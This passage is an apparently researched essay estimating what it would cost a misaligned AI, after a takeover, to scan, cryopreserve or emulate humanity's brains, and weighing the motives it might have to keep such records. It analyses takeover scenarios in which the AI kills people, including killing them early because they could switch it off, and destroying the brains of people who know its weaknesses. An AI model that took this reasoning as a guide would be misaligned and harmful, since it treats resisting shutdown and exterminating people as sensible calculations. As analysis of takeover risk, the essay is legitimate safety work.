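The first row roughly matches a published estimate that imaging one human brain would take 30,000 electron microscopes a decade. Only a few laboratories own more than one of the fastest microscopes, and an advanced electron microscope costs $0.5 million to $10 million. At $100 billion per person, scanning everyone would cost about seven million years of the world's current economic output.

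Switching to light microscopes doesn't help yet. At LICONN's speed, one microscope would need nearly 900,000 years per brain, although faster optics could improve this a great deal. The SYNAPSE project hopes to scan 0.2 cubic millimetres per second with the coarse X-ray method, or about 70 days per brain. At that rate, one X-ray source would need 1.5 billion years to scan 8 billion brains, and the images wouldn't show the synapses.

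All the world's digital storage in 2025, an estimated 16 zettabytes, would hold the raw brain images of about seven people at two bytes per voxel. Current compression methods could raise that to several hundred. An AI scanning billions of people would therefore have to reduce each person's images to a compact record and delete the originals as it went.

### What a much larger industry could change

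A full scan of humanity is impossible with today's technology. An AI that had taken over could improve on this in several ways, some of which require no new science. The fastest microscopes can record 3.6 billion voxels per second, but only in short bursts, and they sit idle most of the time. Running them continuously would make them at least 18 times as productive. Using voxels of 20 nanometres, about the coarsest that researchers consider adequate for synapses, would cut the number of voxels by a factor of eight. Together these changes would reduce the 15 trillion microscopes in the century plan to about 100 billion.

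A hundred billion microscopes is still 13 for every person, but an automated economy can grow. If an AI started with 30,000 microscopes and doubled the number every year, it would have 100 billion after about 22 years. If better designs made each microscope ten times faster, the wait would be more than three years shorter.

Energy could be a tighter limit than manufacturing. If each machine used 10 kilowatts, 15 trillion of them would need almost as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. The improved plan, with 100 billion machines, would need about 50 times what humanity uses now. Most of this power would go to running the machines and very little to the imaging itself. If each 10-nanometre voxel took 1,000 electrons accelerated by 1,500 volts, the electrons for all 8 billion brains would carry about 2 × 10¹⁸ joules, less than half a percent of the energy the world uses in a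 year. The machines could therefore become far more efficient before reaching physical limits.

An AI would still have to measure every brain separately. It might do a quick coarse scan first and look closely only where necessary, or give each neuron its own molecular barcode, so that software could recognise two distant pieces of the same cell without tracing the fibre between them. With a 25-part code, an estimated 10 million of a human brain's 80 billion neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. But viruses have to carry the barcodes into living cells, so an AI would have to treat people before killing them, and the best viruses injected into the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20% of the brain's cells.

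The AI would also have to run experiments. Fixing, staining and expanding tissue takes days, and the only way to find out whether a scan captured enough is to build an emulation and test it, presumably for mice before people. An AI trying to finish quickly might skip the tests and discover too late that its first billion records lacked essential information.

### Preserving brains first and scanning them later

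An AI could avoid much of this difficulty by storing the brains. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, the method in the neuroscientists' survey, preserves a brain in two stages. Robert McIntyre and Gregory Fahy published it in 2015, when both worked at the Californian company 21st Century Medicine. The operator first pumps glutaraldehyde through the brain's blood vessels, which fixes the tissue within minutes. Over the next few hours, the operator adds ethylene glycol, an ingredient of antifreeze, until the tissue contains enough to prevent ice from forming. The operator can then store the brain at about −135 °C, where it becomes a glass-like solid.

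Antifreeze alone draws water out of the brain and shrinks it, making the connections hard to see. Fixing the tissue first prevents decay, so the antifreeze can go in slowly. It also gives some protection if the cooling fails, because a fixed brain doesn't rot the way an unfixed one does after thawing. But glutaraldehyde, the fixative, binds the cells' proteins together, which rules out restarting the brain by ordinary medicine. The method suits someone who intends to scan the brain, or who is counting on repair technology far beyond anything that exists.

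The Brain Preservation Foundation offered prizes for preserving a whole mammalian brain well enough to trace its connections under an electron microscope. 21st Century Medicine won the small-mammal prize in 2016 with a rabbit, and McIntyre and Fahy's method won the large-mammal prize in 2018 with a pig. The judges examined samples from different parts of each brain. Nobody mapped either brain in full or read a memory from it, so the prizes show only that the structure survived.

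Storing the brains would be easy at this scale. Eight billion brains have a combined volume of nearly 10 million cubic metres, which would fill a cube about 213 metres on each side. Once they were in cold storage, an AI could take a thousand years to build better microscopes, or never scan them at all. Deep space is cold enough to preserve them without refrigeration, if the AI could shield them from sunlight and radiation.

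### Reaching people in time

The prize-winning animals were under anaesthetic, with their blood still circulating, when the procedure began. People who have already died are harder to preserve. The fixative has to travel through the blood vessels, and after several minutes without blood flow, some of the smallest vessels may become blocked. Parts of the brain then get no fixative and keep decaying.

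There isn't a sharp deadline for preserving a brain after death. In 2019 researchers at Yale restored circulation and some cellular activity in pig brains four hours after slaughter, although the brains showed no signs of awareness. So a good deal of structure lasts for hours. In 2018 McIntyre's new company, Nectome, preserved a woman's brain starting about two and a half hours after her death. He considered it one of the best-preserved human brains ever, but the delay had still damaged it. Nobody knows when the damage begins to erase memories beyond recovery.

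Much would therefore depend on how the takeover happened. If a robot surgeon needed six hours per person and worked around the clock, it could preserve about 1,460 people a year, so 5.5 million robots could preserve the whole population in a year. The world makes many more cars than that every year. An AI that let people live out their lives would have only about 60 million people to preserve each year, as they died. In principle 41,000 robots could do this, but in practice it would need many more to have one within a few minutes of everybody.

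If the AI killed nearly everyone in a day, as it might with an engineered disease, it would need 2 billion robots already in place. With fewer, most people would lie dead for days or weeks before a robot arrived, and in a warm climate little might be left to record. In *AI 2027*, the killing comes first and the scanning afterwards, which would probably produce a few good records and a great many poor ones.

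Some people could not be preserved, however many robots there were. Advanced dementia destroys much of the brain while the person is still alive, and fires and explosions can leave no brain to scan.

### Recording only a sample

An AI interested in human beings in general wouldn't need to scan everyone. A random sample of *n* people has a (1 − *f*)ⁿ chance of missing a trait shared by a fraction *f* of the population. For a trait found in one person in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 would miss it 37% of the time, and a sample of 10,000 would miss it about once in 22,000 times. The AI could capture more rare traits with a sample of the same size by deliberately choosing people who belong to small language groups, work in rare professions or have unusual medical histories.

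Scanning 10,000 people is a realistic project for a large automated economy. With present microscopes it would take 19 million machines running for a century, but improvements in operating time and resolution would cut that to about 130,000 machines. The AI could recruit or seize healthy people, record their brain activity for months beforehand, add barcodes, and preserve their brains under ideal conditions. Each record would be far better than what a robot could recover from a body found in a street a week after death.

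If an AI scanned a random sample of 10,000 people, any particular person would have a 1 in 800,000 chance of being included. The AI could also preserve everyone's brain as well as possible, scan only the sample, and keep the rest in cold storage in case more scans were useful later.

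## How much cheaper would records or simulations be than living people?

Brain records for everyone alive would fit into roughly 40 tonnes of DNA, about the weight of a loaded lorry. A space habitat for the same people might weigh 80 billion tonnes. But an AI that spread through space could eventually reach so much matter and energy that either option would use only a tiny fraction, and the difference might not affect what it did.

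Paul Christiano, commenting on *But why would the AI kill us?* in 2023, guessed that killing humans would gain an AI between a trillionth and a billionth of all the resources it could ever reach. In 2025 notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt estimated that the AI would lose under a billionth of those resources by preserving the whole Earth, and about a trillionth by keeping people only as emulations. Both think most of the loss would come from delay. Turchin instead counts materials, allowing ten tonnes of habitat per person and a few milligrams of advanced computing material for the information about humans.

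### Sunlight and living space

An AI that wanted as much energy as possible might surround the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth sunlit, it would have to leave a gap. Earth has a radius of 6,400 kilometres and orbits 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so the share of sunlight that it intercepts is

π(6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ 4π(1.5 × 10¹¹)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or less than half a billionth. That is 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts out of 3.8 × 10²⁶. The AI would lose more if the gap also let through light that missed Earth, although collectors further out could catch most of that.

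People need far less energy than Earth receives from the Sun. A human body uses about 100 watts of food energy, so 8 billion bodies use 8 × 10¹¹ watts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Crops turn roughly 1% of the light they receive into food, so a sealed shelter might need 10 kilowatts of light per person. For 8 billion people, that would be 8 × 10¹³ watts, about 1/2,000 of the sunlight Earth receives.

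Turchin bases his figure for materials on the International Space Station, which weighs 300 tonnes and supports six people, or 50 tonnes per person. He assumes an AI could support each person with ten. A habitat for everyone would then use less than one part in 100 billion of the solid material he considers easily available in the inner Solar System. Ten tonnes is optimistic, because the space station receives regular deliveries and its low orbit gives it some protection from radiation. But even at 500 tonnes per person, the habitat would weigh less than a billionth as much as Earth.

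Leaving Earth intact puts the whole planet off limits, so Turchin considers it the option that gives up the most resources. He adds that Earth's gravity makes it a worse place to mine than the asteroids. Taking the planet apart completely would require about 2.5 × 10³² joules, more than the Sun gives off in a week.

### The weight of eight billion records

A petabyte per person is at the low end of the estimates for a list of one brain's connections. For 8 billion people that makes 8 × 10²⁴ bytes. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, notes that present techniques can store hundreds of petabytes in a gram of DNA. At 200 petabytes per gram, the records would weigh

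8 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2 × 10¹⁷) = 4 × 10⁷ grams,

which is 40 tonnes, or 5 milligrams per person. Turchin's few milligrams are therefore about right for one person, and billions of times too low for everybody.

He describes his storage material as holding exabytes (an exabyte is a thousand petabytes). That is enough for everyone's genome (8 billion genomes at 1.5 gigabytes each come to 12 exabytes) and for brain records of several thousand people. Nobody has built anything like it, but it would be much denser than DNA. If 5 milligrams could hold one exabyte, the 40 tonnes would shrink to 40 kilograms.

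The amount of detail needed makes a bigger difference. With extensive molecular measurements, each record might take 1,000 petabytes, and the total would rise to 40,000 tonnes of DNA. Raw microscope images of every brain would need about 70 million tonnes. The brains themselves weigh about 11 million tonnes, so an AI that didn't know which details mattered would do better to keep the brains than the images. All of these totals are less than a thousandth of the weight of Turchin's habitat, and stored records need almost no power.

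Making the records would take a lot of energy. The improved scanning plan described earlier uses 100 billion microscopes for a century, at 10 kilowatts each. The shelter would take about 1,250 years to use that much energy, so scanning with those machines would save energy only if the alternative was to look after people for longer than that. The Sun produces enough energy for the entire project in less than a hundredth of a second, so the amount would be negligible for an AI with a Dyson sphere, but it might matter to an AI that hasn't built one yet.

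### Running everyone at once

The cost of running emulations is much less certain, because nobody knows how much computation a brain needs. Nick Bostrom's paper *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003) cites two estimates for one person. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated about 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain by scaling up from a piece of the retina whose function scientists already understood. Bostrom's own estimate, based on the number of synapses and how often they fire, was 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷.

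A report for Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, examines how much computing power it would take to match what the brain can do, and calls Moravec's approach the functional method. Reproducing one particular brain could take much more computing power than matching its abilities. A pocket calculator, for example, can match an accountant's arithmetic without modelling the accountant.

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail. Modelling each neuron's firing (their level 4) would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second. Adding ion channels and electrical currents (level 5) raises this to 10²², and adding the concentrations of chemicals (level 6) raises it to 10²⁵. The computing power needed is therefore uncertain by a factor of ten million across their workshop's range of levels 4 to 6.

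The table converts these figures into the power needed for 8 billion people, on the assumption that today's AI chips perform roughly 10¹² operations per joule. A millionfold improvement would bring the chips close to the theoretical minimum energy per operation for ordinary computing at room temperature.

| Basis of the estimate | Operations per second, one person | Power for everyone, today's chips | Power for everyone, chips a million times better |
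|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling up from the retina | 10¹⁴ | 8 × 10¹¹ W | 8 × 10⁵ W |
| Synapses and firing rates (upper figure) | 10¹⁷ | 8 × 10¹⁴ W | 8 × 10⁸ W |
| Level 4 | 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁵ W | 8 × 10⁹ W |
| Level 5 | 10²² | 8 × 10¹⁹ W | 8 × 10¹³ W |
| Level 6 | 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²² W | 8 × 10¹⁶ W |

On today's chips, a level 5 emulation of one person would need 10 gigawatts, the output of about ten large power stations. Emulating everyone would take more than 400 times the power that Earth receives from the Sun, far more than living bodies need. With the better chips, level 5 emulations would use about as much power as the shelter, level 4 emulations 10,000 times less, and level 6 emulations 1,000 times more. Greenblatt's assumption that uploads are cheaper than bodies is therefore plausible for an advanced AI, but only if emulating a brain doesn't require too much detail.

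Engineers have proposed computers much more powerful than today's. Bostrom mentions Eric Drexler's design for a machine the size of a sugar cube (excluding cooling and power supply) that would perform 10²¹ instructions per second. Another estimate gives 10⁴² operations per second for a computer with the mass of a large planet. Running everyone at level 6 would take less than a ten-millionth of that planet-mass computer's capacity.

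An AI could also run people slowly. At a thousandth of normal speed, they would need a thousandth of the power, though one year of experience would take a thousand years. The AI could also wait for the universe to get colder, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, as Ord (2021) explains in *The Edges of Our Universe*. In around 500 billion years, the same energy might support a trillion times as much computation as now. Ord treats this as an upper bound, since hardware may not work at such temperatures. Only stored people could benefit, because living people cannot wait that long.

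Here are the four options side by side. The emulation figures are for the better chips.

| Outcome | Material | Continuous power | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth left intact | 6 × 10²¹ tonnes | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Shelter | 8 × 10¹⁰ tonnes | 8 × 10¹³ W | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Emulations, levels 4 to 6 | Unknown | 8 × 10⁹ to 8 × 10¹⁶ W | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Records that nobody runs | 40 tonnes | Almost none | Almost none |

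### Why a month costs more than a planet

These differences look large compared with the output of one star, but an AI that could travel between galaxies would have far more than one star. Its main concern might be how soon it could leave.

The expansion of the universe is carrying distant galaxies away from us, and each year some of them pass beyond the reach of anything that sets out from here. Olson treats the greatest distance that a light signal leaving now could ever cover, about 16.6 billion light years, as a travel budget. Anything that takes time uses up some of it. A year's wait uses one light year. The number of galaxies within reach depends on the cube of the distance, so the share lost is about three times as large as the share of distance lost:

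3 × 1 ÷ (16.6 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Ord gives nearly the same answer, one part in 5 billion per year, or about three galaxies out of 20 billion. The proportion hardly changes for spacecraft that travel well below the speed of light, because they can reach fewer galaxies to begin with and lose correspondingly fewer to a delay.

An AI that is delayed by a month therefore loses about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ of the galaxies it could have reached. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people physically alive would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which fits his figure of well under a billionth. Christiano's range, from a trillionth to a billionth, corresponds to delays of two days to about five years.

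Ord estimates that all the stars in the reachable universe give off about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The sunlight that falls on Earth is about 4 × 10⁻³⁰ of that. An AI that set out less than a trillionth of a second late would lose the same share of the galaxies it could reach.

Sparing Earth might delay an AI because the fastest way to build an enormous industry would probably make the planet uninhabitable. Nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. Humanity's energy use is now about a ten-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth intercepts. If it doubled every year, it would exceed a tenth of that sunlight within ten years, enough to warm the planet by several degrees, not counting any warming from greenhouse gases. To avoid this, an AI would have to limit industry on the ground and move its growth into space sooner.

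The length of the delay depends on how fast the AI's industry grows. Suppose these limits left the AI with half the industry it would otherwise have had when it launched its first spacecraft. The delay would then equal the time its industry takes to double. Christiano guessed that the delay would be closer to a month than a year. He thought people at MIRI, who expect AI to advance much more abruptly, should expect a delay of only hours or days.

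Living things are also a source of fuel. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls from an old calculation that burning a square metre of the biosphere would release about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If the AI had already covered the land with solar panels, burning the biosphere would give it as much energy as ten more days of sunlight. Leaving ten days earlier would gain it about 5 × 10⁻¹² of the reachable galaxies. Christiano considers this negligible compared with the other delays.

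All of these figures assume a patient AI without rivals. An AI that valued things 1% less for each year it had to wait would lose almost a thousandth of the total value by waiting a month, about 50 million times as much as a patient one. An AI with rivals could lose even more. If two AIs of equal size had industries that doubled every month, and one paused for a month to protect people, it would end up half the size of the other. Its share of the total would fall from a half to a third, a loss of a sixth of everything. Christiano thought that conflict between powerful AIs was the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

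### Would an AI choose the cheaper option?

If an AI wanted only to keep its costs down, it wouldn't store records of anyone. Keeping nothing is cheaper still.

MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point about living people in MIRI's 2024 essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He is replying to people who think AIs will leave Earth alone because the Solar System has plenty of room. Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, has about $170 billion, and $77 is the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford to. Even if Arnault gave away $77 at a time at random, he would run out of money before paying for three billion things, and there are many more possible things than that to spend it on.

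The same reasoning applies to 40 tonnes of DNA. An AI with no interest in humans would have no reason to make the records, and would use the material for something else. A loss that is small as a percentage might also still be large to the AI. A month's delay means losing about a quarter of a galaxy, or billions of stars. If the AI valued every extra star as much as the last, this would be a large loss no matter how many other stars it had.

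Yudkowsky doesn't dispute that keeping people alive would take few resources. He calculates that 800 gigawatts would be enough to power every human body. He and Christiano disagree about how likely an AI is to want to do that. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that most societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment or to respect gods they don't believe in. The $77 in Yudkowsky's Arnault example is close to Christiano's $100, but the two examples support opposite conclusions because only Christiano assumes that the donor cares slightly about the cause.

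Suppose the AI does have a slight interest in preserving people. If storing them and keeping them alive would each take almost none of its resources, a motive strong enough to make it store them should usually be strong enough to make it keep them alive, particularly since most people would much rather stay alive.

The delay figures show that the exception is narrow. Suppose an AI would give up some fixed share of its resources to stop people from dying, and regards a brain record as a poor but acceptable substitute. Sparing Earth would take up to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of its resources if the delay is a year. Storing people would take about 10⁻¹², if Greenblatt's figure for uploads is a fair guide to records. The AI could keep Earth if it would give up more than the first amount, and would keep nothing if it wouldn't give up even the second. The saving matters only if the share it would give up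 falls between the two, which differ by a factor of 200. That range is small compared with the range of concern the AI might have for people, which runs from none to a substantial part of its goals.

If the AI has rivals, a much wider range of concern for people could lead it to keep records instead of living people. When a month's delay would lose it a sixth of all its resources, an AI willing to spend 1% of them on people, which is a lot by these standards, could still decide that this was only enough to keep records.

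The argument also fails for an AI that wants information about people but doesn't care whether they live. It can get what it wants from the records, so even a small saving would be a reason not to keep the people alive as well.

Redwood Research's notes suggest that an AI might have a faint wish to keep humans but never act on it. Human organisations are similarly bad at very small, cheap tasks unrelated to their other work, because someone still has to plan them. Greenblatt thinks this outcome is plausible but unlikely. The problem would probably be a bigger obstacle to storing people than to sparing them, at least at first, because people already have homes and farms, whereas storing them would require a vast medical operation.

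### Scanning is dearest when people are most in the way

That operation would be hardest for an AI that had just taken over. Preserving everyone's brain within a year would take about 5.5 million robot surgeons, which couldn't build factories during that time. If an AI diverts 10% of its industry for a year, it loses roughly a tenth of a year's growth. The table applies this rule to economies of different sizes.

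| Robots in the economy | Share needed to preserve everyone | Resulting delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 55% | 200 days |
| 100 million | 5.5% | 20 days |
| 1 billion | 0.55% | 2 days |
| 1 trillion | 0.00055% | 3 minutes |

An AI that delayed its expansion by two days would lose about a trillionth of the reachable galaxies, the same as Greenblatt's figure for uploads. He doesn't say how he arrived at that figure, but an AI with a billion robots could keep the delay that short if it preserved the brains and scanned them later. If it waited until the scanning was done, which might take a century, it would lose about 2 × 10⁻⁸ of the galaxies, around 100 times as much as it would lose by delaying a year to spare Earth.

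A young AI also has the strongest reasons to kill people. They might switch it off, which Turchin estimates would be a billion times worse for the AI than going without the atoms in their bodies. Soares adds that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them may be easier than watching them all. A commenter on his post replied that several AI guards per person would use little energy compared with the person's own body. That may eventually be true, but on today's chips a single guard running at 10¹⁷ operations per second would use 100 kilowatts, a thousand times as much as the person's body.

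Both problems shrink later on. Once the AI has a trillion robots, preserving everyone delays it by only a few minutes, but by then people can't threaten it and guarding them takes few of its resources. It therefore has the least need to get rid of people when it can most easily store them. The AI in *AI 2027* avoids this difficulty by waiting until it has plenty of robots and a use for the space people take up.

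An AI that concluded it had to kill people early could still preserve a sample of them. If each person took six hours, seven robot surgeons working nonstop could preserve 10,000 people in a year.

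## Why would a misaligned AI keep a record of humans at all?

A misaligned AI would get some records of humans without trying. An AI built by today's methods has already trained on a large share of what people have written, and laboratories hold the genomes of millions of people. But brain records would exist only if the AI decided to make them, and even an AI with robots to spare would need a reason to use those robots to preserve people's brains.

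Writers on AI risk have suggested reasons ranging from caution to the prospect of selling people to aliens. Some of these reasons would lead an AI to record everyone, while others would require only a library and a few frozen biological samples.

### Keeping the option open

Turchin argues that an AI should be cautious about killing everyone because it can't reverse that decision, whereas if it spares humanity it can still kill everyone later. He is mostly addressing what he calls a young AI, one that has begun to improve itself but doesn't yet understand the world well. Such an AI can't know what it will find useful in a million years, so it should avoid doing anything it can't undo. He therefore advises it to "kill us in a reversible way" if it has to kill people at all.

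Economists call the worth of being able to decide later "option value". Suppose a record costs a fraction *c* of the AI's resources, the AI has a probability *q* of finding a use for it, and that use would be worth a fraction *V* of its resources. Making the record pays if

*qV* > *c*.

Greenblatt's figure for keeping people as uploads, a trillionth of all resources, can stand in for *c*. If the use would be worth a millionth of the AI's resources, the record is worth making as long as the chance of that use is above one in a million. Turchin values humans much more highly, at 1% or more of everything an AI could own. His only grounds are that the possible uses are numerous and hard to calculate, and that killing people might cause the AI to fail.

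This reasoning suits an AI that is patient, expects to learn things that will change its plans, and takes very small probabilities seriously. Turchin admits that an AI might ignore very small probabilities, since anyone could manipulate an agent that acted on them. He also considers the objection that the chance of humans rebelling cancels out the chance of them proving useful, and replies that the AI could make the risk of rebellion as low as it liked. His reply works better for records than for living people, because stored data can't rebel and the AI can delete it whenever it wants.

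The argument isn't specific to humans and applies just as well to every beetle, reef and riverbed that the AI's factories would destroy. Turchin accepts this, and says the AI should preserve all information because nobody knows which of it will turn out to be critical. An AI that agreed would record the whole Earth in great detail, with human brains as one item among many. If it couldn't record everything in time, it would need some other reason to prioritize humans.

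### Humans as evidence

One proposed reason is that humans made the AI, so studying them could help it learn how AIs arise. Turchin thinks any advanced AI will want to estimate how likely its own development was, because this would help it with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why nobody has seen signs of other civilisations in such a large universe. If AIs usually arise the way this one did, it can guess what sort of alien AIs it may meet in space. Destroying humanity early on would make that research harder.

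This gives an AI a reason to keep good evidence about humanity, but not much reason to keep everyone. Eight billion brains from one planet are still only one sample of how evolved species come to build AIs. The most useful evidence would be the history of the last few decades, including the AI companies' code, emails and training data. An AI that also wanted brains could keep those of the few thousand people most closely involved in building AI.

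Turchin's second argument, which does apply to everyone, is that each person holds a lot of unique information that might be easy to save and almost impossible to reconstruct. This is true, but most unique information is worthless. The exact arrangement of sand on a beach is also unique and impossible to reconstruct. An AI studying human psychology would learn less from each additional brain, because the error in an average shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Going from 10,000 brains to 8 billion would take 800,000 times the effort and make an estimate about 900 times more precise.

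An AI may also be less interested in its origins than we expect. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *Will Future Civilizations Bother to Excavate Our Remains?*, points out that all human civilisations read the texts their ancestors handed down, but almost none besides the modern West have systematically studied the physical remains of earlier ones. He doubts that future civilisations will continue the practice. His examples are all human, and an AI would find excavation far less of a burden than the Romans would have. But if curiosity about the past normally goes no further than reading old texts, an AI might be satisfied with the ones it already has.

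### Selling people to aliens

A record of humans might also be valuable to someone else. As the AI spreads through space, it might meet another civilisation, or an AI that one has built. If they care about humans, or about intelligent species in general, they might pay for the chance to bring humans back. Turchin suggests keeping some humans, or information about them, for this purpose. In 2023, Soares called such a sale plausible under *But why would the AI kill us?*. Two years later, in reply to Greenblatt, he doubted that it was likely and called it a rather specific and narrow outcome. The two statements are compatible, since in the second he was objecting to what he took to be a probability above 50%.

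Humans may have more to hope for from aliens than from an AI they built, because there may be many alien civilisations. If 100 civilisations each had an independent 1% chance of caring about humans, the chance that at least one did would be 63%. Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research use the same reasoning. He expects most outsiders to have better uses for their resources, but thinks it could be enough if a tiny fraction of them compensated the AI. He also lists acausal trade (deals between parties who never meet but can predict each other's choices) and the AI's suspicion that it is in a simulation as possible incentives.

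If keeping records takes a trillionth of the AI's resources and it has a 1% chance of finding a buyer, it needs to expect the buyer to give it at least a ten-billionth of its resources in return. That is about two of the 20 billion galaxies it could reach. A reader of Greenblatt's notes objected that an alien civilisation with billions of galaxies could give up two, but could also use them to create trillions of happy beings of its own. The trade would be worthwhile for the AI only if the aliens were sad that humans in particular no longer existed, in a way that no number of other happy beings could make up for. The reader estimated a chance of about 5 to 10% that any kind of trade with aliens would make an AI care about humans.

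Anyone buying a record of a person would need to know that it was genuine. An AI that understood human brains well could invent eight billion convincing people using far fewer resources than it would need to scan the real ones. If buyers couldn't tell the difference, they would pay only the price of a fake, and the AI would have no reason to make real records. Preserved brains might be harder to forge than data. Kind aliens might also refuse to buy, because paying one AI for the people it had killed would encourage other AIs to kill and sell people too.

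None of this matters to an impatient AI, because it would have to scan humans at the start and might not sell the records for a billion years.

### Caring a little

The simplest reason an AI might keep a record of people is that it cares about them. Christiano thinks an AI could easily care a little about the civilisation that created it. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that preferences seem to form in a messy way, and that he doesn't know of any plausible account of AI psychology that would make him confident an AI wouldn't care at all. He could see the probability that an AI would care slightly being as low as 50%, but not 10%. In a related exchange, he pointed out that humans, the only intelligent species anyone has observed, would spend more than a millionth of their resources on protecting weaker creatures.

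Greenblatt is more confident. He puts the chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive at about 85%, and the chance of a large one, worth more than a thousandth of its resources, at perhaps 30%. These figures cover motives from any source, and he says he puts more weight on trade than on kindness. The reader who doubted the aliens put the chance that an AI would pick up concern for humans in training at only about 1%. Nobody has a way to measure this, and the gap between 1% and 50% suggests that the estimates rest on little evidence.

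"Caring a little" can also mean two different things. Imagine an AI that divides its resources between its main goal, which gets a share *m*, and humans, who get a share *h*, and that gives humans a small weight *ε*. If each extra unit of resources matters less than the one before, its total satisfaction might be

(1 − *ε*) ln *m* + *ε* ln *h*,

and the best choice is to give humans exactly the share *ε*. A weight of one billionth gets them one billionth of everything, a thousand times what Greenblatt thinks uploads would take. But if extra resources never lose their value, satisfaction is (1 − *ε*)*m* + *εh*, and the best choice is to give humans nothing whenever *ε* is below a half. An AI of this second kind would prefer a universe with humans to an otherwise identical one without them, and would still never pay for it. Greenblatt says he has the first kind in mind. He thinks it is natural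 enough, since even people who want as much as possible for their cause probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans would benefit much even if an AI cared about them slightly. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that an AI's other preferences would affect how it acted on that concern. People who want to preserve nature might still, if they had the power, get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat their hosts alive. Similarly, an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change them in some ways first. In one of their examples, an AI has something like curiosity and something like a conservationist streak. Observers might call those drives humane, but the AI could end up keeping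 a version of humanity edited to suit its taste.

They also think that a concern for "free people getting what they want" could go wrong in many ways even if no other preference interfered with it. The AI might grant every wish, including the first one someone makes for humanity's destruction. It might enforce the moral views of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all living things count as people almost equally and build a paradise for nematodes.

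In one of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, an AI decides it can't spare much matter for humans, so it digitises everyone's brain, puts the results into a simulated environment and leaves them alone. The first people to work out how to control the environment become permanent dictators of "some lonely clump of computers floating in space". Yudkowsky and Soares say their examples aren't predictions. They mostly expect that AIs won't pick up preferences from whatever concepts appear in their training data, a tendency they regard as a human quirk, and that if one did, the result would be stranger than any of these examples.

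Saving matter would be a weak motive, since even a habitat for living people would need very little of it, but the example doesn't depend on why the AI keeps the records. The AI records everyone well and even runs them as simulations, yet the result is still terrible because the AI doesn't care what happens to the people afterwards.

In his exchanges with Soares, Christiano answered the distortion argument by saying that if people tried to help some weaker creatures and the creatures hated the idea, most people would try something else. He added that people don't need much philosophical precision to notice that someone doesn't want to die. Soares replied that he was less worried about creatures who object than about creatures who agree to each step and end up somewhere they would never have chosen. The conversation led Soares to think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep existing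 people and warp them instead of killing them.

Distortion is less likely to stop an AI from recording humans than to stop the recorded people from having good lives. An AI that planned to improve on humans would have a use for the originals, much as a translator has a use for the source text. But it might throw them away once it had something it preferred.

### Reasons to keep nothing

An AI has no reason to keep a record of humans if it doesn't care about them, expects no one to buy the record, and has learned what it wants to know. Soares compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the car was invented and which survive largely because some people like them. He doesn't think humans would be useful enough to survive without being liked, because a capable AI could rearrange their atoms into something that served it better. The same applies to storage, because once the AI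 knows how to design minds, it can fill the space with ones more useful to it than human minds.

In some outcomes, nobody could decide to keep a record. Turchin concedes that his appeal would fail with an automated economy that had outgrown human control, or with an AI too limited to follow the argument. It would probably also fail if two AIs were fighting over the world, since neither could spare robots for the work. But having several AIs might help if they were at peace, because only one would need an interest in humans to make the records, provided that the others let it reach people in time.

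An AI might also believe that it could work out human minds from theory and text. It might be right about human minds in general, but text records too little about individuals. Someone who writes a million words in a lifetime leaves about 6 megabytes of text, less than a hundred-millionth of a one-petabyte brain record. Even a perfect theory of the brain couldn't fill in what came from the accidents of that person's life. An overconfident young AI might destroy people's brains before discovering its mistake.

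Keeping records could even be dangerous for the AI. Anyone who obtained good records could in principle revive people who knew how to build a second superintelligence, the same threat that Soares thinks living people would pose, though an AI capable of reading brain records would hardly need their help. But in the first months after a takeover, some people would know passwords, weak points in the AI's design, or where its backups were, and a rival could learn a great deal from their brains. A careful AI might destroy those brains and keep the rest. Later, the records might serve mainly as evidence of what the AI had done, which could be a problem for it if it met aliens who cared about how it had treated humans.

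Finally, an AI might dislike humans. Christiano mentions this possibility, and Greenblatt considers it unlikely but not negligible. Such an AI would have a reason to delete any existing records.

### How much would each motive save?

The motives differ greatly in what would satisfy them.

| Reason to keep a record | The least that would satisfy it | What recording everyone would add |
|---|---|---|
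| Keeping options open | Whatever would be hardest to recreate, probably preserved brains | Individual detail that nobody could rebuild later |
| Studying evolved minds | Genomes, texts and a few hundred or a few thousand brains | Rare skills and conditions |
| Studying the AI's own origins | Company records, and perhaps the brains of the people who built it | Almost nothing |
| Selling to curious aliens | A sample that they accept as genuine | Some variety |
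| Selling to aliens who want the people back | Full records of as many people as possible | More people to sell |
| Concern for humanity as a species | Genomes, and enough culture to raise new humans | Very little |
| Concern for the people alive at the takeover | Full records of all of them | Everyone whom a sample would leave out |

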